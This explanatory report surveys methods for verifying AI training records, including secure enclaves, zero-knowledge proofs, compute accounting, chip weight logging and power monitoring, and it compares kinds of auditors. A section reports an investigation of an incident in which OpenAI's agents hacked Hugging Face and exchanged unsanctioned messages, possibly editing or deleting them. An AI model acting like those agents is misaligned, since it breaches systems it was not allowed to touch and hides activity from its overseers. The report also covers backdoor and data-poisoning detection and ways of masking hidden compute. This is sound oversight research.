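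It is hard to get both sides to trust the same machines, because the developer may fear that its data will be secretly copied and the auditor may fear that the chips have been rigged. One remedy would be to buy more machines than the centre needs and let each side pick some at random to take apart. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order", though they have hostile governments in mind. A facility run by a third party might be enough for an ordinary company audit, but nobody appears to have demonstrated one for training records.

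### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't normally read or change what happens inside. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program the enclave is running:

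1. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the code and settings loaded into it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, which prevents the developer from reusing an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurement with a list of approved hashes, the reference manifest.

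*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* shows how to build a record, called an attested bundle, around such a report. The bundle is designed for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications, but most of its parts have equivalents in model training.

| In the grant bundle | Possible equivalent for a block of training steps |
|---|---|
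| Hash of the application as submitted | Hash of the source documents |
| Hash of the cleaned-up text | Hash of the tokenised batches |
| Hash of the complete input to the model | Hash of the starting state and the batches |
| Measurement of the model, scoring rules, prompt and software | Measurement of the training code and settings |
| The output and its hash | Hash of the state after the block |
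| The processor's signed report, and a timestamp from an outside authority | The same |

The enclave signs the bundle with a key created for that session, and the processor's report links that key to the enclave. An outside verifier then checks that the processor's signature leads back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches the manifest, that the output matches its hash, that the hash of the application matches the file the agency received, and that the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates any dispute.

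These five checks leave a gap, because software outside the enclave cleans up the text. A dishonest agency could drop a paragraph at that stage, and the enclave would correctly process the shortened version. The paper's security analysis relies on the auditor also repeating the conversion on the original file and comparing hashes. An auditor of training would have to do the same for tokenisation, because otherwise the enclave could process batches made from different documents.

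The grant paper favors an independent custodian for the manifest, on the grounds that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept the manifest. If a developer alone approved the hashes, the processor would certify only that the developer ran what the developer had approved.

### AFTUNE: training outside the enclave, checking inside it

Enclaves on ordinary processors are too slow and too small for training large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that training a small image model entirely inside an enclave took 211 seconds instead of 7. The paper's system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary graphics chips and uses an enclave only for checks afterwards.

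AFTUNE divides a fine-tuning run into blocks by layer and step, so one block might cover 4 layers over 8 steps. During training, the software saves and hashes the values passing forward into and out of each block, the gradients passing back, and the weights and optimizer state at the block's start and end. An enclave can then recompute that block without loading the rest of the model. Neighbouring blocks share these records at their boundaries, so a provider can't give one block a false input without also changing the recorded output of the block before it. The client chooses which blocks to check and receives only the results.

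The tests covered two image models and two open language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. For the language models, the costs were:

| Model | Added training time | Storage per 2,048 samples | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 s |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 s |

Larger blocks reduce the added training time and storage but take longer to check. If storage grew in proportion to the data, fine-tuning the Llama model on 200,000 samples would need 13 to 20 terabytes.

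The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on what it did. By the paper's calculations for the Llama model, checking 5 per cent of the blocks would give an 87 per cent chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the provider had instead poisoned a tenth of the data, checking 20 per cent of the blocks at random would give only a 36 per cent chance of catching it. Aiming half as many checks at the blocks that read the data would raise this to 98 per cent, apparently because those checks would cover about four-fifths of such blocks.

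These odds for poisoned data assume that the client supplied the dataset and kept its hash. A developer that trains its own model also supplies the data, so the committed dataset could contain a poisoned file from the start.

AFTUNE also accepts small numerical differences. In its tests, planting a backdoor or changing a chosen answer required weight changes far larger than rounding errors. But those tests measured single attacks, and a provider could change the weights slightly in every block.

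Enclave-based verification depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the physical security of a machine that usually belongs to the party being audited. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves, for example by measuring timing or power use. Some graphics chips now offer enclave-like protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

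### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the statement is that the final weights result from particular starting weights, data and rules. Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system Akgül and colleagues published in October 2025, proves this for a whole fine-tuning run.

The developer first commits to the starting weights, the settings and a Merkle tree of the dataset. It can then draw the batches from a public seed, which lets anyone work out which examples they contain. If it draws them in secret instead, it has to prove that every example belongs to the committed tree.

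Next, the software turns each training step into equations between whole numbers. Take the simplest update rule, w′ = w − ηg, with a weight of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.2. The new weight is 0.498. Multiplying every number by 1,000 gives 500, 10, 200 and 498, and the rule becomes

1,000 × (500 − 498) = 10 × 200

Both sides equal 2,000. If the developer had skipped the update and kept the weight at 500, the left side would be 0. A real step needs equations for the model's predictions, the gradients and the full AdamW rule. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

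Most of the computation in a training step consists of long sums, and the sumcheck method lets an auditor test a sum without seeing every term. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. These numbers are the values of f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4 + 2x. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 10.
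2. The auditor picks a random x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 14. The developer sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y, and the auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) = 14.
3. The auditor picks a random y, say 3, and computes h(3) = 2. The developer opens its commitment at that one point, and the auditor checks that f(5, 3) is also 2.

To claim a total of 11, the developer would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 4 + 3x, which agrees with the true formula only at x = 0. For any other x, the developer would need another false formula in the next round, and would almost certainly fail at the opening. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a huge prime, which gives about 2²⁵⁴ possible values for each random choice. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The formulas in this example reveal something about the secret numbers,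 so real systems hide the formulas with further commitments. These systems also usually derive the random choices from a hash of the earlier messages, so the auditor doesn't have to take part.

The proof for each step connects a hash of the model before the step to a hash of the model after it. The software then combines the step proofs in stages into one short proof for the whole run.

### What researchers have proved so far

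Early proofs of training covered tiny models. A comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2023 system that handled a model with about 1,000 parameters. Kaizen, from 2024, needed 882 seconds for each training iteration of an image model with 10 million parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another early system, ZkAudit, which proved that committed weights came from committed data and then let auditors request further calculations on either.

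Verifiable Fine-Tuning uses LoRA, so it only has to prove updates to a small set of added weights. With passages of 2,048 tokens, proving a training step took 16.8 seconds with the smaller of two sets of added weights and 31.2 seconds with the larger. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds. A version with a different proof system produced a 5.7-megabyte proof. The simplified arithmetic made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent.

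It is hard to know what these times mean for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the model's size as not reported. Akgül and colleagues give a default batch of 64 sequences, yet their proofs took a fraction of the time others have needed for one example. Perhaps the base model was very small, or the proof left out part of the computation.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result with stated model sizes in *zkLoRA*, published at a security conference in 2026 as VeriLoRA. They proved LoRA steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each step used one training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking took less than four seconds. If the developer had to repeat the commitments at every step, proving 200 such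 steps would take 15 to 45 hours.

According to Xia and colleagues, proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One reason is that the proof often uses 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocated 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on one chip only because it handled the layers one at a time.

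If proving a run takes a thousand times as much compute as training, proving the example run would take 1.17 million chip-hours and cost about $2.3 million. The real figure would probably be higher, because pretraining changes every weight at every step, whereas LoRA leaves most of them fixed. A developer could save money by proving only the steps that an auditor picks at random after the records are sealed, as the older system VeriML did for small models. The auditor would then detect a false step only if the sample included it.

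Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a different claim. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, not counting the commitment to the weights. The smaller models' proofs were 17 to 20 megabytes. These totals are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs, not timings of complete audits.

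A longer training run does not increase the computation the proof needs, because the proof contains nothing about training. The proof could still help an auditor check the claim about private medical messages. If the auditor already had some of the suspected messages, an unusually low loss on them would suggest that the model had memorised them, though an ordinary loss would not show that they were absent from the training data.

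### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What the auditor sees | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | Whatever the developer opens | Any machines and software that the developer supplies | Re-runs and staff time | No published on-site test; re-running has worked at 14 billion parameters |
| Trusted data centre | A verdict and hashes | The operator, and the checks on its machines | A guarded facility, plus re-runs | None |
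| Secure enclave (AFTUNE) | A verdict, hashes and a signed measurement | The chip maker, and the machine's physical security | 11–36% more training time for language models, plus storage and checks | 14 billion, fine-tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The proof and public hashes | The cryptography and the checking software | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion, single LoRA steps |

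For a large pretraining run, on-site inspection is the only one of these methods a developer could realistically offer now. A proof makes more sense for a short fine-tuning stage that matters to the claim, such as safety training, particularly if many outsiders want to check it.

No method in the table shows that the data is labelled correctly. Akgül and colleagues simulated a rule that limited examples tagged as medical to 5 per cent of each epoch, and their system proved that the run obeyed it. Because the proof counts tags, it would still be valid if the developer had tagged private medical messages as general text before committing to the dataset. An enclave would likewise process the mislabelled file and sign an accurate record of doing so.

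A developer can also hide data in the starting weights. It could train a model on the medical messages, commit to the resulting weights, and prove only the harmless fine-tuning that followed. A valid proof also doesn't rule out other runs. The auditor can compare the hash of the released model with the one in the proof, which would expose further training of that model, but abandoned runs and other models would not appear in the proof.

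A proof also covers only the rules written into its equations. If those equations didn't connect the batches to the committed dataset, the developer could train on any data. The auditor therefore has to read the encoded rules, or rely on someone who has.

### Why the auditor should still see some raw records

Developers have good reasons to keep these records secret. A developer cannot get a stolen checkpoint back, and whoever has a copy can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Every auditor who holds the weights is another target for thieves. Reward code and data mixtures are even easier to steal, since a person can memorize the important parts. People whose messages are in the training data also have an interest in limiting who else reads those messages.

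The auditor's argument for direct access is that a proof or an enclave can check only what someone thought to check in advance. A person reading the records may notice an odd file name, an engineer's worried comment or a dataset that appears twice. Wirecard's auditors had plenty of documents about the company's money but didn't check with the bank that supposedly held it. A valid proof about a mislabelled dataset could falsely reassure an auditor of AI training in the same way.

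The two sides can often settle this with a small sample. The example run processed about 40 million documents. After the seal, the auditor could choose 300 at random, read them on the developer's premises, and check their hashes against the committed batches. If 1 per cent of the documents were private medical messages, the auditor would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reading the sample would take five hours at a minute per document. If only one document in 10,000 were medical, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 for the same chance. It would then be more practical to run a search program over the data on the developer's machines and read only the documents it flags.

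## Looking for missing runs and missing entries

Re-running a step, reading a batch on site and checking a proof all start from something in the record. If the developer trained the model on private medical messages in a run it never logged, the auditor has no checkpoint to load and no entry to compare. Omission is therefore harder to detect than alteration, which shows up when an entry no longer matches a hash that an outsider already held. To find an unlogged run, the auditor needs some other trace of it, such as the chips it occupied, the electricity it used or the weights it produced.

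| What is missing | Example | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Entries inside a run | The developer switches off logging for 50 steps | The state after the last logged step does not match the state before the next one |
| A branch or restart | The developer trains five variants and exports only the one with the best safety score | Hashes lodged with an outsider during training; chip-hours that no entry explains |
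| Training after the recorded end | The developer fine-tunes the last checkpoint on the medical messages and releases the result | The released weights do not match the last checkpoint |
| A whole run | The developer trains a second model on the messages and uses its answers as training data | Bills, power readings and the memories of staff |

### Defining the population and counting entries

Nobody can judge whether a record is complete without a written definition of what it should contain, which auditors call the population. "All training relevant to version 1.0" is a poor definition because the developer decides what is relevant. "Every job of more than 10 chip-hours on the developer's cloud account between January and April" is better because the cloud provider can produce the same list independently. However, a developer could split a longer fine-tuning run into several jobs that each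 fall below this threshold, since 10 chip-hours are enough for about 85 steps of the 7-billion-parameter example run. The auditor should therefore add up the small jobs as well.

The definition also has to specify whether a run counts if none of its weights end up in the released model. A second model trained on medical messages could write training examples for the released one or grade its answers. A claim about the released model's data would be misleading if the record left out the second model's training run.

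Counting the entries comes next because it takes almost no work. In the example log, the sequence numbers should run from 1 to 10,060 without a gap, including the 60 repeated steps, and the step number should fall back only at the recorded restart. A developer that dropped entries before building the hash chain could renumber the rest, but the state hashes also have to be continuous from one entry to the next. If 50 unlogged steps changed the weights, the developer would have to falsify a state hash to hide the gap, and re-running that block would expose the false hash.

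The timestamps are also worth checking for gaps. At 6.6 seconds per step, a two-hour gap with no recorded crash would leave enough time for about 1,090 steps of unrecorded training.

### Tracing the weights to the deployed model

The auditor then traces the weights through the whole record, first regenerating the starting weights from the seed and comparing hashes. Scher and Thiergart recommend provably random starting weights, because a developer could otherwise avoid detection by splitting a large run into several small ones.

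After checking that each restart began from a saved checkpoint, the auditor runs the conversion script on the last checkpoint and compares the hash of the resulting file with that of the model customers use. Even one extra step of fine-tuning would almost certainly change the hash.

Checking the hash of a model's weights against the record is easy if the model is downloadable. If it is hosted, the auditor has to see the hash computed on the machines that serve customers. The auditor should also repeat the check without warning, because the developer could swap the weights afterwards. A service may run several versions of a model, such as a compressed one for cheaper requests, and each has to be linked to the record separately.

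An unbroken chain is no help in finding abandoned branches or separate runs, because the deployed weights don't descend from them.

### Comparing the record with outside sources

An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing all the work the machines did with the work in the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The verifier estimates the total computing a party used and checks that declared uses account for a high share of it. If little is left over, the party could not have done a large undeclared run on those machines.

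A cloud bill gives the total chip-hours. The scheduler log, which lists each job with its machines and its start and end times, is more useful because it separates one job from another. But the log counts as outside evidence only if the cloud provider keeps it. A developer that rents whole machines may run its own scheduler, and the provider then knows little more than when the machines were on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply as moderately effective, but notes that nobody currently uses them to enforce export controls.

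If the developer owns its chips, the auditor needs an inventory of them. An inspector can check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory, but serial-number stickers are easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials against names submitted beforehand, examine labels for tampering and test that the equipment works.

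Unlike an exporter hiding smuggled chips, who has to make missing chips look present, a developer hiding a training run wants to keep working chips off its list. Sampling from that list will never find them, so the auditor should ask the sellers how many chips they delivered.

### Reconciling OPEN-1B's token count

The figures that Donaghy and colleagues published for OPEN-1B, the reproducible model described earlier, are detailed enough for a worked example. They declare 400.0 billion tokens and 27.8 days of active training, and they measured a speed of 169,400 tokens per second:

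169,400 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds per day × 27.8 days ≈ 407 billion tokens

The result is 1.7 per cent above the declared total. The run had seven segments and therefore six restarts, which could explain part of the difference. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, restarting from the latest one each time would repeat at most about 600 steps, or 2.8 billion tokens. The speed is also approximate, since it comes from a separate 30-step test at the batch size used for most of the run.

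The step count can be checked from the batch sizes, which grew twice during training:

| Stage | Tokens processed | Tokens per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 4 billion | 3,145,728 | 1,271.6 |
| Main | 356 billion | 4,718,592 | 75,446.2 |
| Late | 40 billion | 9,437,184 | 4,238.6 |
| Total | 400 billion | | 80,956.4 |

The run would therefore pass 400 billion tokens during step 80,957, which is the number of steps declared.

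The step times don't quite account for the whole run. The median step took 28.0 seconds in the main stage and 47.1 seconds in the late stage, for a total of 26.8 days. The warm-up, with its smaller batches, should add no more than 0.4 days. That leaves about 15 hours, enough for about 1,900 more steps. Repeated steps could account for nearly five of those hours, and saving about 810 checkpoints at 45 seconds each would account for the other ten. Both explanations are plausible, but an auditor would want to see the repeated steps and checkpoint saves in the log.

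All of these numbers come from Gensyn, the company that trained the model. They agree with each other, which helps catch mistakes but is not independent proof, because a developer inventing a run could easily choose figures that multiply correctly. Gensyn rented its six machines from Google Cloud, so an auditor could ask Google how long they ran. The answer should be about 4,250 machine-hours for the 29.5 days between the start and end of the run.

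Google's answer would confirm the time but not the tokens. Ordinary PyTorch on the same machines was 6.7 times as fast as the reproducible software with hashing, so the same 27.8 days could have held 2.7 trillion tokens of other training. One version of compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with this by assuming that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

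Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The verifier estimates it on the high side so that a developer can't hide a second run by claiming that its software is slow. But this would be unfair to Gensyn, whose software really is slow. At PyTorch's speed, the declared training would account for only about 4,700 of the 32,000 chip-hours. A developer with unusual software therefore has to let the auditor time it.

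Scher and Thiergart give a more ordinary reason for a mismatch, which is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may therefore use 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an auditor accepts that explanation without checking it, the developer could hide 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations of other work.

A project's total compute bill should also be much larger than its final run's. One graph from Donaghy and colleagues shows an earlier attempt that ran past 25,000 steps before they changed the design. At the final run's speed, those steps alone would have taken about eight days. Their PyTorch comparison run would take about four days on the same cluster. The 27.8 days include neither run. If the scope is everything that led to the released model, including failed attempts, the auditor also needs records of the earlier attempt.

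### Interviewing staff

Some people at the developer will usually know about a hidden run, because somebody has to choose the data and start the job. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, noting that both have strong precedents and can help verify many kinds of claims.

The auditor should interview engineers one at a time, before showing them the list of runs. The auditor can ask which runs they started, which attempts they gave up on, and who can start a job with logging switched off. If an engineer mentions a second round of safety training that isn't on the list, the auditor can look for it in the scheduler log. An interview that turns up nothing is weak evidence that the list is complete, because people forget, may fear for their jobs, and on a large project often know only their own part.

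### Chips that record what they train

Bills and interviews can reveal that some work is missing, but rarely what it was. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed having the chips keep a record. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly pause the chip and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware would then save a hash of the copy where only it can write, or sign the hash and send it to a trusted server. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could load innocent weights just before each copy.

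For every saved hash, the developer must later produce a matching training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints of a declared run. The inspector then tests whether that run would have produced the hashed weights. A hidden run would leave hashes that match no declared run, so the inspector could detect an omission in much the same way as an alteration.

Because an owner might tamper with the firmware, inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect that year reduces to

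n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e⁻ᶠᵀ))

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q the share of the owner's chips that took part, f the number of snapshots per chip per day, and T the number of days between rounds of inspection. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ operations at full speed. With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, a participating chip has a 95 per cent chance of holding a recent snapshot. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which needs only ten chips for a year, they would need about 24,300.

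Smaller runs are easier to find if the auditor can trust the firmware and read every chip's log. The example run used about 49 chip-days, so it would leave about five snapshots and have a 99 per cent chance of leaving at least one. A hidden fine-tuning run of 100 steps would have only about a 5 per cent chance of leaving one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each chip would have to save about six snapshots a day.

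Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Firmware can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The plan also depends on tracking who owns each chip, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about.

In their November 2024 survey of ways to verify international agreements, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging "medium" and estimated it would take one to five years to design and introduce. They gave the same rating to proving that a transcript matches the logged weights (one to three years) and to compute accounting (less than a year). "Medium" means the method needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in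 most of these estimates, which assume political support like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Two years later, no chip maker appears to offer weight logging of the kind Shavit described. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips to verify every job, so that a developer could show that its declared jobs add up to its data centres' full capacity. The companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is still a development plan. It estimates that one tool alone, which would translate chips' programs into a common language for describing jobs, would take about four person-years. Liu and Sharma's software, described earlier, fingerprints the weights at every update, but a developer could start another run without it.

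### Measuring power from outside

Researchers have made more practical progress with power measurements, which don't require new chips. But the simple meter reading described earlier can miss a lot of hidden work. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. Suppose an honest operation can use anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. For 1,000 declared operations, the auditor has to accept any reading up to 1,500 units. A developer that performs them with 1,000 units can use the other 500 for hidden work.

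*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on NVIDIA's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is a cautious upper limit, but one tested schedule did hide work equal to 0.41 times that capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. Even 6 per cent of a large data centre's capacity is enough for a substantial training run over several months.

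Outsiders can learn more from the pattern of a data centre's power use than from the total. Training repeats the same kind of step, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tracked this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. An operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations by varying the work in each step, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, varying the work this way also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same loss.

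*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach on a real chip. The verifier first records the electric current while the chip does only its declared work, then flags any later current that looks different. The monitor caught nearly all the hidden training, including training disguised in several ways, and rarely raised a false alarm. But the reference recording must be complete and contain only declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later accept similar training without any sign of a fault. The auditor therefore has to check the reference recording for omissions too.

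### Testing coverage in the OpenAI investigation

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how outsiders can test whether they have received everything. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They worked with transcripts of the agents' actions rather than training logs, but OpenAI selected the data, so they faced the same difficulty as an auditor of training logs would.

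The investigators had about 285 transcripts on their first visit, at the end of July. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which could miss agents that had helped in other ways. The investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had built the datasets, and returned on 5 and 6 August to clarify them. They described the remaining gaps in a second report. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300, more than four times the original number. OpenAI used a much simpler rule to select this set, including every transcript from two models during the week of the incident that mentioned the address of the agents' main message board.

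To test the larger set, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from a separate copy of the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. However, most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of system resets, and some seemed to end early. The researchers therefore estimated that the dataset contained only "a bit over 90%" of the activity.

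An auditor of training records can do the same with 100 jobs from the cloud provider's scheduler log, looking for each one in the developer's record. The sample has to come from the outside source, because a sample from the record can only show that the listed runs exist. If all 100 jobs turn up, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of jobs are missing. The sample could still fail to include a single missing run, so if the provider can supply the whole list, software should check every job against the record.

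In the test at OpenAI, the company also supplied the copy of the message board, and the investigators could request data but not search its systems themselves. An auditor should try to avoid this weakness. Agents had also communicated through other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software. Wijk and colleagues found this figure consistent with their own understanding but did not check it carefully. They also couldn't rule out that agents had deleted or edited messages before OpenAI made the copy.

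### Wording a completeness statement

An auditor can rarely justify the sentence "the record is complete". A useful statement gives the scope, the sources that the auditor compared with the record, and the gaps that remain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it could read:

> We looked for all training between 1 January and 30 April 2026 that contributed to version 1.0 of the model, including abandoned attempts and any runs that produced its training data or graded its answers. The record contains one run with two segments and 10,060 executed steps. Its hashes connect the random starting weights to the file customers now use. The cloud provider told us directly that the developer's account used 1,290 chip-hours in this period. The recorded steps used 1,177 of these, short tests used 60, and start-up and idle time took up 31. We could not explain the remaining 22, enough for about 190 training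 steps. We also interviewed four of the five engineers who could start jobs on the account. The developer states that it used no other accounts or machines, but we have no independent evidence of this. We found no sign of an unrecorded run, but we cannot rule out one that fits within these gaps.

A gap of 22 chip-hours is less than 2 per cent, so it hardly matters for the claim about computing power. But it is serious for the claim about private medical messages, because 190 steps could process about 760 million tokens.

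## Choosing the verifier: independence, access and legal powers

An auditor who cannot account for 22 chip-hours needs more evidence, such as the scheduler log for the developer's cloud account or an interview with the fifth engineer. The developer may refuse to provide either. The auditor's options then depend on who hired them, what the contract allows and whether any law obliges the developer to answer.

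### Six kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Records it can compel | Who may publish | If the developer refuses records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer, by contract | None beyond the contract | Usually the developer | The auditor can qualify its opinion or resign |
| Non-profit evaluator | Donors, though the developer may supply free computing | Both, by agreement | None beyond the agreement | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions | The evaluator can report the refusal, if the agreement allows it |
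| Accredited private verifier | Usually the developer | Published standards and the contract | None, unless a law adds a power | Depends on the accreditation rules | The verifier can withhold its approval |
| Government body | Taxpayers | The law, or a voluntary agreement | In the EU, documents and access to the model; under voluntary agreements, none | The government, within secrecy rules | In the EU, a fine |
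| Joint or international body | Member governments | A treaty | Whatever the treaty grants | The members | The members decide how to respond |
| Many volunteers | The volunteers | Each volunteer | None | Anyone | The claim stays unchecked |

Companies hire auditors to check their accounts. This works tolerably because the law requires many companies to publish audited accounts, so an auditor's resignation is a serious problem for them. But an AI developer whose auditor resigns over missing training records can hire another or do without. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies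 they audit. A body modelled on the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

Customers could put some of the missing pressure on developers. If a health ministry bought only audited models, a developer that refused to share its records with auditors would lose the sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers adopt such a rule, particularly in health and defence.

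A non-profit can operate without the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission to see the records. METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of leading AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can afford to refuse a bad agreement, but it would then see no records.

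Government bodies are often in the same position. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British AI institutes as voluntary. In one project, the American institute received early access to a ChatGPT agent and looked for security flaws, which is different from checking how OpenAI trained the model.

No international body has power over training records today. One would be most useful where rival governments have to trust the same finding, since neither would accept the other's inspectors alone. Volunteers don't need a treaty, or anyone's approval to publish, but they can only test what a developer has released, such as the material Gensyn released for OPEN-1B.

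A developer can choose more than one verifier from the table. A non-profit or a hired auditor could do the technical work while a regulator held the power to demand records, which would combine specialist skill with a penalty for refusal.

### The four Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore define AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The levels cover a whole company's safety and security practices, so the last column is only one way to apply them to training records.

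| Level | What the auditor relies on | Possible access to training records |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company; conclusions mainly about one system | The developer chooses the export, and the auditor checks it and tests the steps that the developer opens |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements; a view of the whole company | The auditor draws the sample after the seal, chooses whom to interview and writes to the cloud provider directly |
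| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The auditor searches the developer's systems and compares all its computing with the declared runs |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The auditor also measures the machines independently, so that a secret run would leave a trace outside the developer's control |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and recommend funding research and trials.

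The top level is demanding because a deceptive developer can prepare for every check it expects. Ten matching blocks from the example run would not raise an audit above AAL-1, because re-runs cannot reveal a model trained on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

The levels also affect how long a finding stays useful. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about version 1.0 of the example model would lapse once the developer fine-tuned it again.

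Some caution about the proposal is reasonable, because its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, and of a firm that works on AI insurance. These organisations would gain work if audits became normal. But the proposal's description of current practice agrees with the contracts that have since become public.

The industry's own account gives developers more control. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers that belong to the Forum, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring a fresh view and can confirm the developer's tests, apply different methods, or add expertise the developer lacks.

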